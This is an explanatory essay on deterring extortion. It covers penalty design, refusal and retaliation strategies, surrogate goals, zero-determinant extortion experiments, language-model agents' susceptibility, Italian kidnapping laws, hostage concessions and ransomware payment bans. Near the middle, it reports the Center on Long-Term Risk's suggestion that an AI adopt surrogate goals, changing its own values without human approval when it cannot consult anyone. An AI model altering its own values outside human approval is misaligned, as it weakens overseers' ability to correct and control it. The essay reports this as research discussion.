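The table compares several penalties at q = 0.5. Its third column gives Alice's extra expected loss from pressing the button after Bob has refused.

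| Penalty | Value of the threat if p = 0.8 | Extra cost of executing it | The threat pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $500 | 33% |
| $1,500 for threatening | −$50 | $500 | 83% |
| $3,000 for executing | $400 | $2,000 | 67% |
| $1,500 for threatening and $3,000 more for executing | −$350 | $2,000 | 92% |
| $4,500 for threatening | −$1,550 | $500 | Never pays |

The last penalty is the best deterrent for an agent that calculates correctly. But some agents will make threats anyway because they overestimate their chances of escaping punishment, and this penalty gives them no extra reason to spare Bob. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation, it is executed threats that could ruin the future, so it may be worth tolerating a few more threats if fewer are carried out. If Alice has only $4,500 to lose, every dollar added to the penalty for threatening leaves a dollar less to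 punish her for carrying out the threat. Polinsky and Shavell suggest partly getting around this by putting more effort into catching kidnappers who kill.

The size of the gap also affects the target. *Threats and Criminal Deterrence in Several Dimensions* argues that victims are less likely to submit if they can see that the offender has a lot to lose by going further, and counts this as a separate goal of criminal law that legislatures have overlooked. In the table, a $3,000 penalty for executing the threat leaves it worth $400 to Alice if Bob gives in 80% of the time. If he notices that pressing the button would now cost her $2,000 and gives in only half the time, the threat is worth −$500.

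A stranger suggestion in the article is to punish a repeated threat lightly if the victim has already paid once. Victims would then expect another demand and have less reason to meet the first. The article rightly advises caution, because a victim who pays anyway becomes easier to extort again.

Weiss (2021), in *The Robber Wants to Be Punished*, argues that punishing threats can lead to more robberies. A robber who will go to prison for the threat gains less by withdrawing it, so his victim has more reason to believe he will carry it out. Whether this happens depends on how the penalties combine. Suppose the total penalty is $3,000 for executing a threat and nothing for withdrawing it. Pressing the button then costs Alice $2,000 more than backing down. If the enforcer adds a $2,900 penalty for withdrawn threats but keeps the total for execution at $3,000, the difference falls to $550. It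 stays at $2,000 if the $3,000 for executing is added to the penalty for threatening. Weiss's argument is therefore a good reason to add the penalties together, which is possible only while the threatener has something left to lose.

The effect of a penalty for carrying out a threat depends on whether the threatener can commit to acting. *Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) analyses a threatener who can't. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he gets no money, because the victim knows he would back down. The extra penalty matters more when carrying out the threat would benefit him. If pressing the button would give Alice a fearsome reputation worth $800, she would gain $300 on net by pressing it. At q = 0.5, an additional penalty of more than $600 would remove her reason to do so.

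A penalty can deter Alice only if she considers it before she binds herself to press the button, because once bound she will press it if Bob refuses, whatever the penalty. If she commits first, or deliberately ignores the penalty, Bob loses his money and the enforcer punishes her without preventing anything. To deter such agents, the enforcer has to penalize the threat or the commitment itself, early enough to affect whether they make it.

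### Agents that no penalty deters

Some agents have too little to lose for a penalty to deter them. If Alice had less than $700, even certain punishment would not make her threat unprofitable. The Y-agents, who hold 1% of the world and threaten to destroy all of it unless they get half, are a more serious case. They stand to gain 49 points or lose 1, so the threat pays if the majority gives in more than 2% of the time. If an enforcer were certain to take away their original 1% after a successful threat, that threshold would rise only to about 2.04%. Taking back the other 49 points would remove the profit, but the Y-agents could respond by threatening to destroy the world again.

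Baumann suggests ensuring that all future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough to fear retaliation. One way might be to require a deposit from any agent that wants to trade with the others, which it would forfeit if it made a forbidden threat. But agents that are more vulnerable to enforcers may also be more vulnerable to extortionists.

Some agents may not care about destruction, even their own. F measures how bad the penalty is by the threatener's values, so confiscating property doesn't penalize an agent that has no use for it. But an agent that demands resources must want them for something, and an enforcer can usually threaten to take resources of the same kind. An agent is harder to deter if it wants a concession that nobody can confiscate. For example, it might demand that Bob stop creating something it dislikes, and be content to lose everything it owns once he has stopped.

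An agent may also be out of range, which makes q zero. The same distance protects Bob's property, but it does not protect him from a value-destroying threat. If the distant agent demands goods, the others can stop the shipment, but if it demands that Bob change what he does at home, they have nothing to intercept and his remaining defence is to refuse.

### Whether punishment is also a threat

An enforcer that announces a fine for extortion is threatening to make Alice worse off unless she obeys. Some agents may refuse to give in to any threat, so that nobody gains by threatening them. If Alice is one of them, she will ignore the fine too. If collecting the fine costs more than it brings in, an enforcer that can predict this has no reason to punish her, and her threat against Bob is again worth $700.

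This objection assumes that the enforcer would punish her only to change her behaviour. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had it been impossible to make the threat. Otherwise, it is a warning. If an enforcer can take $1,500 from Alice at a cost of $200, it gains $1,300 whether or not she ever obeys. Her refusal to respond to threats doesn't help her, because the fine makes her extortion unprofitable all the same. (An enforcer that profits from fines may also be tempted to invent offences.)

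An enforcer might also punish Alice as an example to others. If most potential threateners respond to penalties, punishing the few who don't may be worthwhile. The threat to punish her is still contrived in Elhauge's sense, since the enforcer would have no reason to make an example of her if it could not threaten anyone. Punishing her would deter no one in a population where every agent ignored penalties.

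Agents that refuse threats on principle may have a similar reason not to make them. Baumann considers an updateless agent, which chooses its policy as if it did not yet know what situation it would be in. Such an agent might reason that it was as likely to be a target as a threatener, and decide never to extort anyone. He says this requires its decisions to correlate strongly enough with those of other agents. This reasoning would not stop an agent from making threats if it refuses them only because its designers made it stubborn.

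Returning the money to Bob can also deter Alice even if she ignores every announcement, as long as she still learns what her own actions earn. If the enforcer recovers Bob's payment with probability q and imposes no other penalty, her threat is worth 0.8 × $1,000 × (1 − q) − $100, which is negative when q is above 87.5%. Restitution does not help Bob if he refuses to pay and Alice presses the button.

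Incapacitation makes the offence physically impossible, so it doesn't require compliance. Stigler notes that an offender can't repeat his crime while he is in prison. Similarly, an enforcer that disables Alice's button doesn't depend on her beliefs or values. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, distinguishes harming someone to prevent a wrongful act from threatening harm to dissuade him. It is permissible to kill someone who one reasonably fears is about to kill, but in other cases one may threaten harm without being entitled to inflict it. An enforcer could therefore justify disabling the button after Alice has made her threat more easily than disarming every agent that might one day make one.

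It would also have to be very reliable. If the enforcer disables the button after nine out of ten refusals, Bob's expected loss from refusing falls to $1,000, exactly what Alice is demanding. At any higher success rate, he does better to refuse. But Alice could lower her demand to $10, and then he would do better to refuse only if the enforcer succeeded more than 99.9% of the time.

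## Checking whether targets can stop extortion by themselves

Punishing extortion collectively takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense only where targets can't protect themselves. A target can try to protect itself by refusing every demand, refusing most of them, retaliating, or arranging for the threatener to aim at something harmless.

### Refusing every demand

If Alice knows that Bob will never pay, she gains nothing by threatening him, and she loses $500 if she presses the button. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann points out that paying may cost Bob more than the demand, because it encourages others to threaten him. If paying Alice attracted nine more demands of $1,000 and Bob paid those too, he would lose as much as if she had pressed the button.

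Bob's problem is getting Alice to believe he would refuse to pay, since once she has made the threat he would rather lose $1,000 than everything. He could announce publicly that he never gives in, so that paying would ruin his credibility. Baumann's example is the US policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. A law against paying would also make Bob's refusal more believable.

Some threateners will go ahead even if Bob always refuses, because they misjudge him or have already committed themselves. Suppose everyone who could threaten Bob would do so if he always paid, and a share e of them would threaten him and carry out the threat even if he always refused. For each potential threatener, paying costs Bob $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000 × e on average. Refusing is cheaper only if e is below 10%, the $1,000 demand divided by the $10,000 harm.

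This is discouraging for targets of value-destroying threats, where the harm can be far worse than meeting the demand. If Alice can cause suffering that Bob considers a thousand times worse than giving her what she asks for, a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if fewer than one threatener in a thousand would go ahead regardless.

### Refusing just often enough

Bob can deter Alice without refusing every time. With no enforcer, Alice profits from a threat on average only if he gives in more often than C / (C + D), or one time in three. Suppose Bob uses a random device that has him pay 30% of the time. Then she loses $50 on average by making a threat. If she makes one anyway, Bob's expected loss is $7,300, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

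A fixed rate doesn't work if Alice can choose the demand. With the device still set to 30%, she could ask for $5,000 and make $1,150 on average. Bob has to pay large demands less often than small ones:

| Alice demands | Bob must pay less often than | Bob's expected loss at that rate if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 83% | $1,750 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 9% | $9,545 |

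To draw up this schedule, Bob must know what pressing the button costs Alice. If it costs her only $50, he can pay a $1,000 demand less than 5% of the time if the threat is to be unprofitable. If pressing it benefits her, perhaps because it frightens other targets, no rate of refusal makes the threat unprofitable. The schedule also assumes she always carries out the threat. If she backs down after half of his refusals, each refusal costs her only $250 on average, and he can pay less than 20% of the time.

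Alice must also be unable to predict the device. If she could read Bob's source code and work out his next random number, she would threaten him only when he was about to pay, so paying even occasionally would make him a profitable target.

### Hitting back

Bob could instead retaliate with the second button from Baumann's example. If he is certain to do so, executing the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, and her threat is profitable only if he gives in more than 71% of the time. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to retaliate, the threshold is 60%.

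But the second button costs Bob $1,000 and doesn't bring back what he has lost, so Alice may doubt that he would press it. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That is plausible for people, who often want revenge, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an agent without such feelings. If Bob prepares a counterthreat, other agents may not be able to tell whether he means to defend himself or to threaten them. A willingness to retaliate can also escalate a conflict until both sides are much worse off.

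Other preparations are less dangerous. Bob could keep his wealth in a form useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, or become such a valuable trading partner that few would want to lose his business. Baumann also suggests that an agent might split into many subagents. If Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob, she could gain less from threatening any one of them, yet all ten might retaliate. If she threatened all ten at once, each might refuse in the hope that the others would pay. But if they failed to coordinate, she could extort them one at a time. Baumann isn't confident that splitting up would help, and thinks joining with others might work better.

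### Contests of commitment

All these defences depend on which side can commit first and convince the other that it has. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) illustrates this with the following game. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

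Column does better by playing left whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays top, so each gets 2. Now suppose Column can first commit to play right if Row plays top, and left otherwise. Row would then get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Column gets 3. Column would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat, just as Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button. If Row can commit to top before Column commits to anything, the threat is useless.

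Harrenstein and colleagues avoid the question of who goes first by assuming a fixed order, but still find that committing early is not always better than committing late. In another of their games, each player can gain by committing to a move, but if both commit without convincing each other, both end up with nothing.

Either agent could win if Alice and Bob can read each other's source code. Alice might see that Bob never pays and leave him alone, or Bob might see that Alice always carries out her threats and pay her. Baumann finds both outcomes equally plausible at first sight. Being better at prediction may even be a disadvantage. If only Bob can read the other's code, Alice can commit to her threat and be sure he knows, but she can't see whether he has committed to not paying.

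Whether targets can stop extortion also depends on how the agents make decisions. An agent that considers only what its next action will cause might be unable to commit to pressing the button, so Bob could ignore its threats. As a target, though, the same agent would give in to any sufficiently credible threat. An agent that also considers how others predict its choices might refuse even when giving in looks less harmful. Its reputation for refusing could prevent threats, but only if threateners act on their predictions.

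The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, describes a case in which both sides lose. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so each may lock in its demand before discovering that the other has done the same. They could instead promise to withdraw their demands if the demands turned out to be incompatible, but each might keep its unconditional commitment for fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

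### Redirecting the threat

If no one can guarantee that commitments won't collide, agents might at least reduce the damage when they do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off and some better off, regardless of their original strategies. Let p be the strategies they would have used, f(p) the modified strategies, and u an agent's payoff. Then u(f(p)) must be at least as high as u(p) for every agent and every p under consideration, and higher for some. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division of what they are arguing about.

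One example is a surrogate goal, which gives an agent something harmless for others to threaten. Suppose Bob starts responding to threats against a worthless token exactly as he responds to threats against his money. Destroying the token would cost Alice $400, compared with $500 for destroying his money. If he gives in 80% of the time in both cases, threatening the token is worth $720 to her and threatening his money is worth $700, so she threatens the token. If he refuses, she destroys the token and he keeps his money, so his expected loss falls from $2,800 to $800. Bob doesn't otherwise have to change what he wants, as long as he responds to both threats in the same way.

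Alice still makes a profit. Such arrangements preserve each side's bargaining power, which the Center on Long-Term Risk counts as an advantage because neither side becomes easier to exploit and conflict doesn't become more likely. But this also means a surrogate goal doesn't protect Bob from losing his wealth to extortion. It could greatly reduce the suffering from executed threats while leaving threateners as rich as before.

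Going along with the plan also has to be in Alice's interest. If Bob has nothing real at stake, he may be tempted to refuse more often, and if she expects this, she will threaten his money instead. More generally, agents that expect conflict to do little harm may make higher demands. Others will therefore accept an arrangement only if their participation doesn't encourage such demands, and the Center has not settled how to define that condition. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

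Another approach is a renegotiation program, which makes the same demands as the original program but offers a less destructive fallback if the agents' demands conflict. In the Center's example, two agents negotiating over the values of a successor demand 50% and 80%. Under their original programs, the second agent would trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still attempt to take over, but without the device. According to the Center, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which each agent would choose an arrangement that left it no worse off than if it had conceded everything. The Center wants to know whether some of these conditions can be relaxed, specifically those concerning what agents believe and what they can verify about how others would otherwise have acted.

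Developers could rule out these solutions by accident. For example, if a company forbade its AI to change its own values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't consult anyone.

### Extortion without an announcement

There are more experiments on a subtler form of extortion, which arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average scores whatever the other does. Some of these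 strategies are extortionate. If x is the extortioner's average score, y the target's, and P the score for mutual defection, they enforce

x − P = χ(y − P)

where χ is greater than 1. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always χ times the target's.

The strategy needs to remember only the last round. In one version with χ = 3, which researchers have used in several experiments, the extortioner defects in the first round and then follows these rules:

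| Last round | Extortioner's score | Target's score | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the target cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/13 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013), give a short proof of why this works. Count the extortioner's chance of cooperating as 1 in a round in which she cooperates and 0 in one in which she defects. From each round to the next, it changes by

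[(her score − 1) − 3 × (the target's score − 1)] / 13.

After mutual cooperation, for example, this is (2 − 6) / 13, or −4/13, so her chance falls from 1 to 9/13. The chance can't keep rising or falling forever, so the changes average zero in a long game. The expression in square brackets must therefore also average zero, which gives x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

If the target always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages 3.73 points and the target averages 1.91, so her gain over mutual defection is 2.73 and his is 0.91. If the target never cooperates, each gets 1. His best response is to cooperate every time, even though she then earns almost twice as much as he does.

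This differs from Alice's threat in ways that make the experiments weaker evidence about explicit extortion. The extortioner never states a demand, so the target has to infer it from her moves. Defecting also earns her more points in the current round, whereas pressing the button costs Alice money. A target who gives in is also better off than under mutual defection. If mutual defection is the baseline, the extortioner is only driving a hard bargain, and a prohibition based on Nozick's conditions would allow it. The experiments are better evidence about whether people will accept a loss to resist an unfair arrangement than about whether they will risk ruin.

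### When extortion survives evolution

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Extortion did badly in populations of more than about ten players. As extortioners became more common, they met each other more often, and two extortioners each score only what they would from mutual defection. The most successful players tended to cooperate after a round in which both players had made the same move, and to defect otherwise. Extortioners did help cooperation get started, because they could replace players who always defected, and more cooperative players could then replace them.

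The result was different when the two sides came from separate populations. One simulation had 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts. If both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. If the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they did well at first by exploiting their hosts, but the hosts eventually evolved to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. The slower species won because it kept its strategy long enough for the faster one to adapt to it. This resembles the contests of commitment, in which the more stubborn agent can force the other to give way. It also suggests that extortion is a greater danger when threateners and targets are permanently different kinds of agents, because threateners then don't have to face each other.

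### When people resist

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was a program. Half faced one of two extortionate programs, and half faced one of two generous ones, which encouraged cooperation but never tried to earn more than the student. Although all the programs gave students a similar financial incentive to cooperate, students cooperated 67.7% of the time against the generous programs and 34.2% against the extortionate ones.

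The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The program in the table above made 19.2 cents per round, about half the 37.3 cents it would have earned if students had always cooperated. A student who resisted by cooperating 10 percentage points less lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous programs.

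Resistance made extortion less profitable than generosity, but the extorting program still earned nearly twice the 10 cents it would have received from mutual defection. An extorter therefore has an incentive to stop only if it has a more profitable way to deal with its partner, and a threatener with nothing to trade may not have one.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that students had resisted extortion because they thought they were playing against a person, or because 60 rounds left too little time to learn. They assigned 256 students to an extortionate or a generous program, for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only some of them that they were playing against a computer. The extortionate program scored higher than the generous one only when students knew they were playing against a computer and played 500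 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round while the generous program averaged 2.26. These students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

Longer games didn't by themselves help the extortioner. When students didn't know they faced a computer, generosity had an even larger advantage in the 500-round games than in the short ones. One explanation for why this knowledge mattered is that people demand fairness from other people but not from machines. Another is that there is no point in trying to teach a lesson to a program that can't change. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but if the second is right, a threatener could gain by proving that its policy is fixed, and an AI agent might be able to do so by showing its code.

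Extortion also survives when the target is easy to replace. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, put 167 students into groups in which one powerful player played separate games with two others. In some groups, the powerful player could also swap one of them every ten rounds for an inactive fourth player, who earned nothing while inactive. A powerful player counted as an extortioner if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate. Of the 29 powerful players who could replace a partner, 13 were extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who could not.

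Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game, while other powerful players with the same option earned 22.1 cents. Their partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the partners of non-extortioners. Resistance no longer penalized extortioners much, because they could bring in someone more compliant. The few partners who tried to resist were usually replaced soon afterwards, and the questionnaires suggest that many of them regretted resisting. An outside enforcer could have removed the incentive to extort with an expected fine of just over 5 cents per game.

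Even between equals, extortion can persist despite resistance if the reward for winning is large enough. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), 51 pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either player could win it, and the rest had no bonus. The bonus was about two thirds of what a player would earn if both cooperated in every round.

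Without a bonus, students cooperated 55% of the time, and some of them used strategies that looked generous. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35%. Where only one player was eligible, 10 out of 18 won it. Partners often responded to exploitation by defecting, but the players who looked like extortioners did not become more cooperative later in the game. This resistance penalized them, since they earned less from the game than the generous players in pairs with no bonus, but the €10 bonus was large enough to put them ahead. (Becks and Milinski acknowledge that these players were not strict extortioners in Press and Dyson's sense.) A threatener who wants to frighten the next target has a similar bonus, since she benefits from winning even if she loses money in the conflict with this one.

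A threatener can also benefit from what targets know about her. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) used a different game, in which only one of the two players could earn more than the 4 points for mutual cooperation. Each of the 112 students kept the same role but met a new partner every round. Some potential targets saw how often their partner had cooperated across all previous rounds, while others saw only the partner's most recent move.

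When targets could see the overall cooperation rate, 10 out of 29 potential extortioners averaged more than 4 points. When students instead submitted their strategies in advance for a computer to play, 17 out of 29 did. None of the 27 whose targets saw only the last move did so in either version. A target who sees a 75% cooperation rate can accept that rate and defect against anyone who falls below it. If he sees only the last move, he can't distinguish someone who defects a quarter of the time from someone who always defects, so he has to punish every defection, which gives potential extortioners a reason to cooperate fully.

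All the targets who saw the overall rate were willing to tolerate some exploitation. When they submitted strategies, 17% accepted partners who cooperated only a quarter of the time, the lowest rate at which cooperating could still make sense for them. More information about a threatener therefore doesn't necessarily protect her targets, and it may help her establish exactly how much she can take before they resist.

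### How AI agents respond

AI agents may resist less than people do. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) matched small open-weight language models against the four kinds of program from the 2014 experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The researchers measured how much more the models cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much less they cooperated after an opponent exploited them.

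Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after an opponent defected. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to favour immediate points, which undermined long-term cooperation. Several of them were more likely to return cooperation when the prompt reminded them to maximise their total over all rounds.

Compliance can make sense within a single game, because full cooperation earns the most against these extortionate programs. It becomes a problem when extortioners can choose whom to approach, since they will look for agents that don't retaliate. The models had only about 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about more capable agents. But the effect of a short reminder suggests that how easily an agent can be extorted may depend partly on how its developer or user instructs it. Users who want an agreeable assistant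 may end up with one that needs other agents to punish threats against it.

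## Deciding whether to penalise targets who pay

A target who pays protects himself but encourages the threatener to try someone else. Suppose Alice could threaten 100 people like Bob and can't tell in advance which of them will pay. She demands $1,000 from each, and if one refuses, she spends $500 to destroy his $10,000. The table shows what happens if she threatens all 100 whenever threats are profitable on average.

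| Targets who would pay | Alice's average gain per threat | Targets' combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | $100 | $640,000 |
| 34 | $10 | $694,000 |
| 33 | −$5 | $0, because she makes no threats |

The thirty-fourth payer saves himself $9,000, but he makes the threats profitable and costs the other 99 people $693,000. Refusal is a public good because everyone benefits from the deterrence, whether or not they refuse. Since each target bears the whole cost of his refusal, too few will refuse. A personal policy of refusing protects someone only if threateners can tell him apart from people who pay.

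A rule against paying can also do harm if it stops too few payments. If a campaign persuades 60 of the 100 targets to refuse, the group's combined loss rises from $100,000 to $640,000. If it persuaded seven more, Alice would give up and the group would lose nothing. Real threateners' costs vary, so the change would be more gradual.

### What each rule has to achieve

The simplest rule punishes only Alice. If 80% of targets pay and she has a 50% chance of being punished, a penalty of just over $1,400 deters her. Bob can still pay to protect himself, but if he does so quietly, the enforcer may never hear about it.

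A payment ban needs a much heavier penalty. Paying saves Bob $9,000, so the expected fine must exceed that to deter him. If the enforcer detects half of all payments, the fine must exceed $18,000, but Bob would have only $9,000 left after paying. A ban on paying to avert a severe threat therefore has to make payment impossible or rely on something other than fines, such as prison. Bans should work better on officials and managers, who would risk the punishment personally while their organisation suffered most of the harm from refusing.

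A fund could instead compensate targets who refuse. If it promised Bob slightly more than $9,000 whenever Alice pressed the button, he would do better to refuse. If all 100 targets joined and five threateners carried out their threats anyway, the fund would pay out about $45,000, or $450 per member. It would need some way to detect staged threats, and members might take fewer precautions. Insurance that reimburses ransoms encourages targets to pay, since it makes paying cheaper.

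Finally, the law could let Bob pay, report Alice and reclaim his money. Suppose targets who refuse always report her, and a report raises the chance of catching her from 10% to 60%. If caught, she must pay a $1,500 fine and return any payment. If 80% of targets pay and keep quiet, her threat is worth $320 to her. If that 80% pay and then report her, it is worth −$680. The prospect of a refund may persuade more targets to pay, but even if all of them paid and reported her, the threat would be worth −$500.

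This works only if Bob can report safely. Reporting raises his expected refund by $500, so he would be deterred by a 6% chance that Alice would respond by destroying his remaining $9,000.

### Freezing the family's money

Italy tried to make ransom payments impossible. A law of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families, a step previously left to each magistrate's discretion. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

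Kidnapping nearly disappeared, but most of the decline came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, combined police records with published case histories to count 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. Kidnappings averaged 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, with few after that. Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation and think families very probably kept paying.

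Barbieri and Mete give more weight to political pressure and law enforcement. Television showed the victims' suffering, and politicians who feared for their seats responded with tougher prison conditions and armed operations. At Luino, the authorities killed all four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Drug trafficking was also becoming a safer way for the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, to make money. Barbieri and Mete rely heavily on one case and can't document the state's secret dealings with kidnappers, so their evidence is better at casting doubt on the freeze than at proving what ended the kidnappings.

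Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988. His family paid one billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the law did not yet require it. Casella escaped after 743 days. Barbieri and Mete found that families often felt betrayed by such freezes and looked for other ways to pay, so a measure meant to help the police could lead families to stop cooperating with them.

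The freeze may also have changed how kidnappers operated. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examines 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. The researchers expected the law to encourage quick ransoms, before the authorities could act, and to prolong other cases while families raised money in secret. After 1991, captivities did tend to be either very short or very long. After allowing for a long-term rise in duration, the researchers found that victims were about three times as likely to regain their freedom on any given day after the law as before it.

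That estimate rests on fewer than 20 kidnappings after the law. The researchers also excluded 28 deaths, so their data can't show whether the freeze made captivity more dangerous. They report that the freeze made kidnappings of four days or less more common, but the estimated effect has 47 zeros after the decimal point, so it is hardly evidence of an increase. And if families stopped reporting quick kidnappings for fear of a freeze, the apparent fall in crime overstates the real one.

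Determined families could still get around the law. In the late 1990s, Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. They demanded ten billion lire and received five billion despite the freeze, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reported that public anger over this and another case led a senator to propose making ransom payments legal again. He called the problem a tragic choice, which seems right, since the state was asking one family to accept a terrible loss to benefit families nobody could identify.

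Punishing only kidnappers also has risks. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (2015), Detotto, McCannon and Vannini examined Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the additional penalty for murder. The trend reversed after Italy raised the penalty for killing a hostage. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's example of a kidnapper who faces no further punishment for killing his victim.

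### Governments that refuse concessions

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist hostage-takers since 1973, although it has allowed families and companies to pay. Researchers disagree about whether this policy protects Americans.

Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016) makes the best statistical case for refusing. It compares three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. Its model estimates how earlier concessions affected later kidnappings, while allowing the average number of kidnappings to change abruptly at certain dates. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage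 taking* (2009), an earlier study of several kinds of hostage-taking, also found that past concessions affected future kidnappings more than violent endings or deaths did.

The concessions may not have caused the increase. A group that becomes more skilled at kidnapping may take more hostages and win more concessions. The countries' behaviour also differed less than their reputations suggest. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten countries known for paying. Some of the concessions for Americans may have been payments by families or other governments.

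Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, doubts that it does. One terrorism database records 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. If refusing to pay deterred kidnappers, one would expect fewer kidnappings of Americans and Britons than of French and German citizens, whose governments reportedly pay. But the figures are raw totals, and Jenkins acknowledges that more Americans and Britons may have been living or travelling in dangerous places.

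Mellon, Bergen and Sterman reached a similar conclusion in New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), after studying 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. However, they found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. A study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins summarises, found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Hatred of the United States probably accounts for part of the gap.

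Comparisons between countries can't settle whether refusing to pay deters kidnapping. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can find and learn the nationality later, an American refusal makes kidnapping slightly less profitable everywhere and protects French travellers as much as American ones. The figures would then show no advantage for Americans whether or not the policy worked. They do show fairly clearly that most of the harm from refusal falls on hostages from the countries that refuse.

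Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the kidnapped American ambassador in 1969, and later 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina, only the government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas turned to corporations, which were richer, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Families in the United States routinely pay criminal kidnappers, often with the FBI's help, yet such kidnappings are rare because kidnappers usually go to prison. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations matters most. That favours punishing the threatener, at least where police can reach him.

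### Ransomware bans in late 2026

Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to return it or keep it private. Police often can't reach the attackers, so governments have looked for ways to stop victims from paying.

Britain has the most ambitious plan. According to the Cabinet Office's December 2026 press release, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the government plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, schools, councils and power stations. Medium and large businesses will have to report attacks, and smaller firms will share £90 million of support for their defences. The government intends to put the ban in the National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that it has not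 given a timetable or said how it would enforce the ban.

Other bans are also narrow. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies to pay ransoms. In 2023, members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments, jointly stated that institutions under their national governments should not pay. The statement has no legal force and does not cover private companies.

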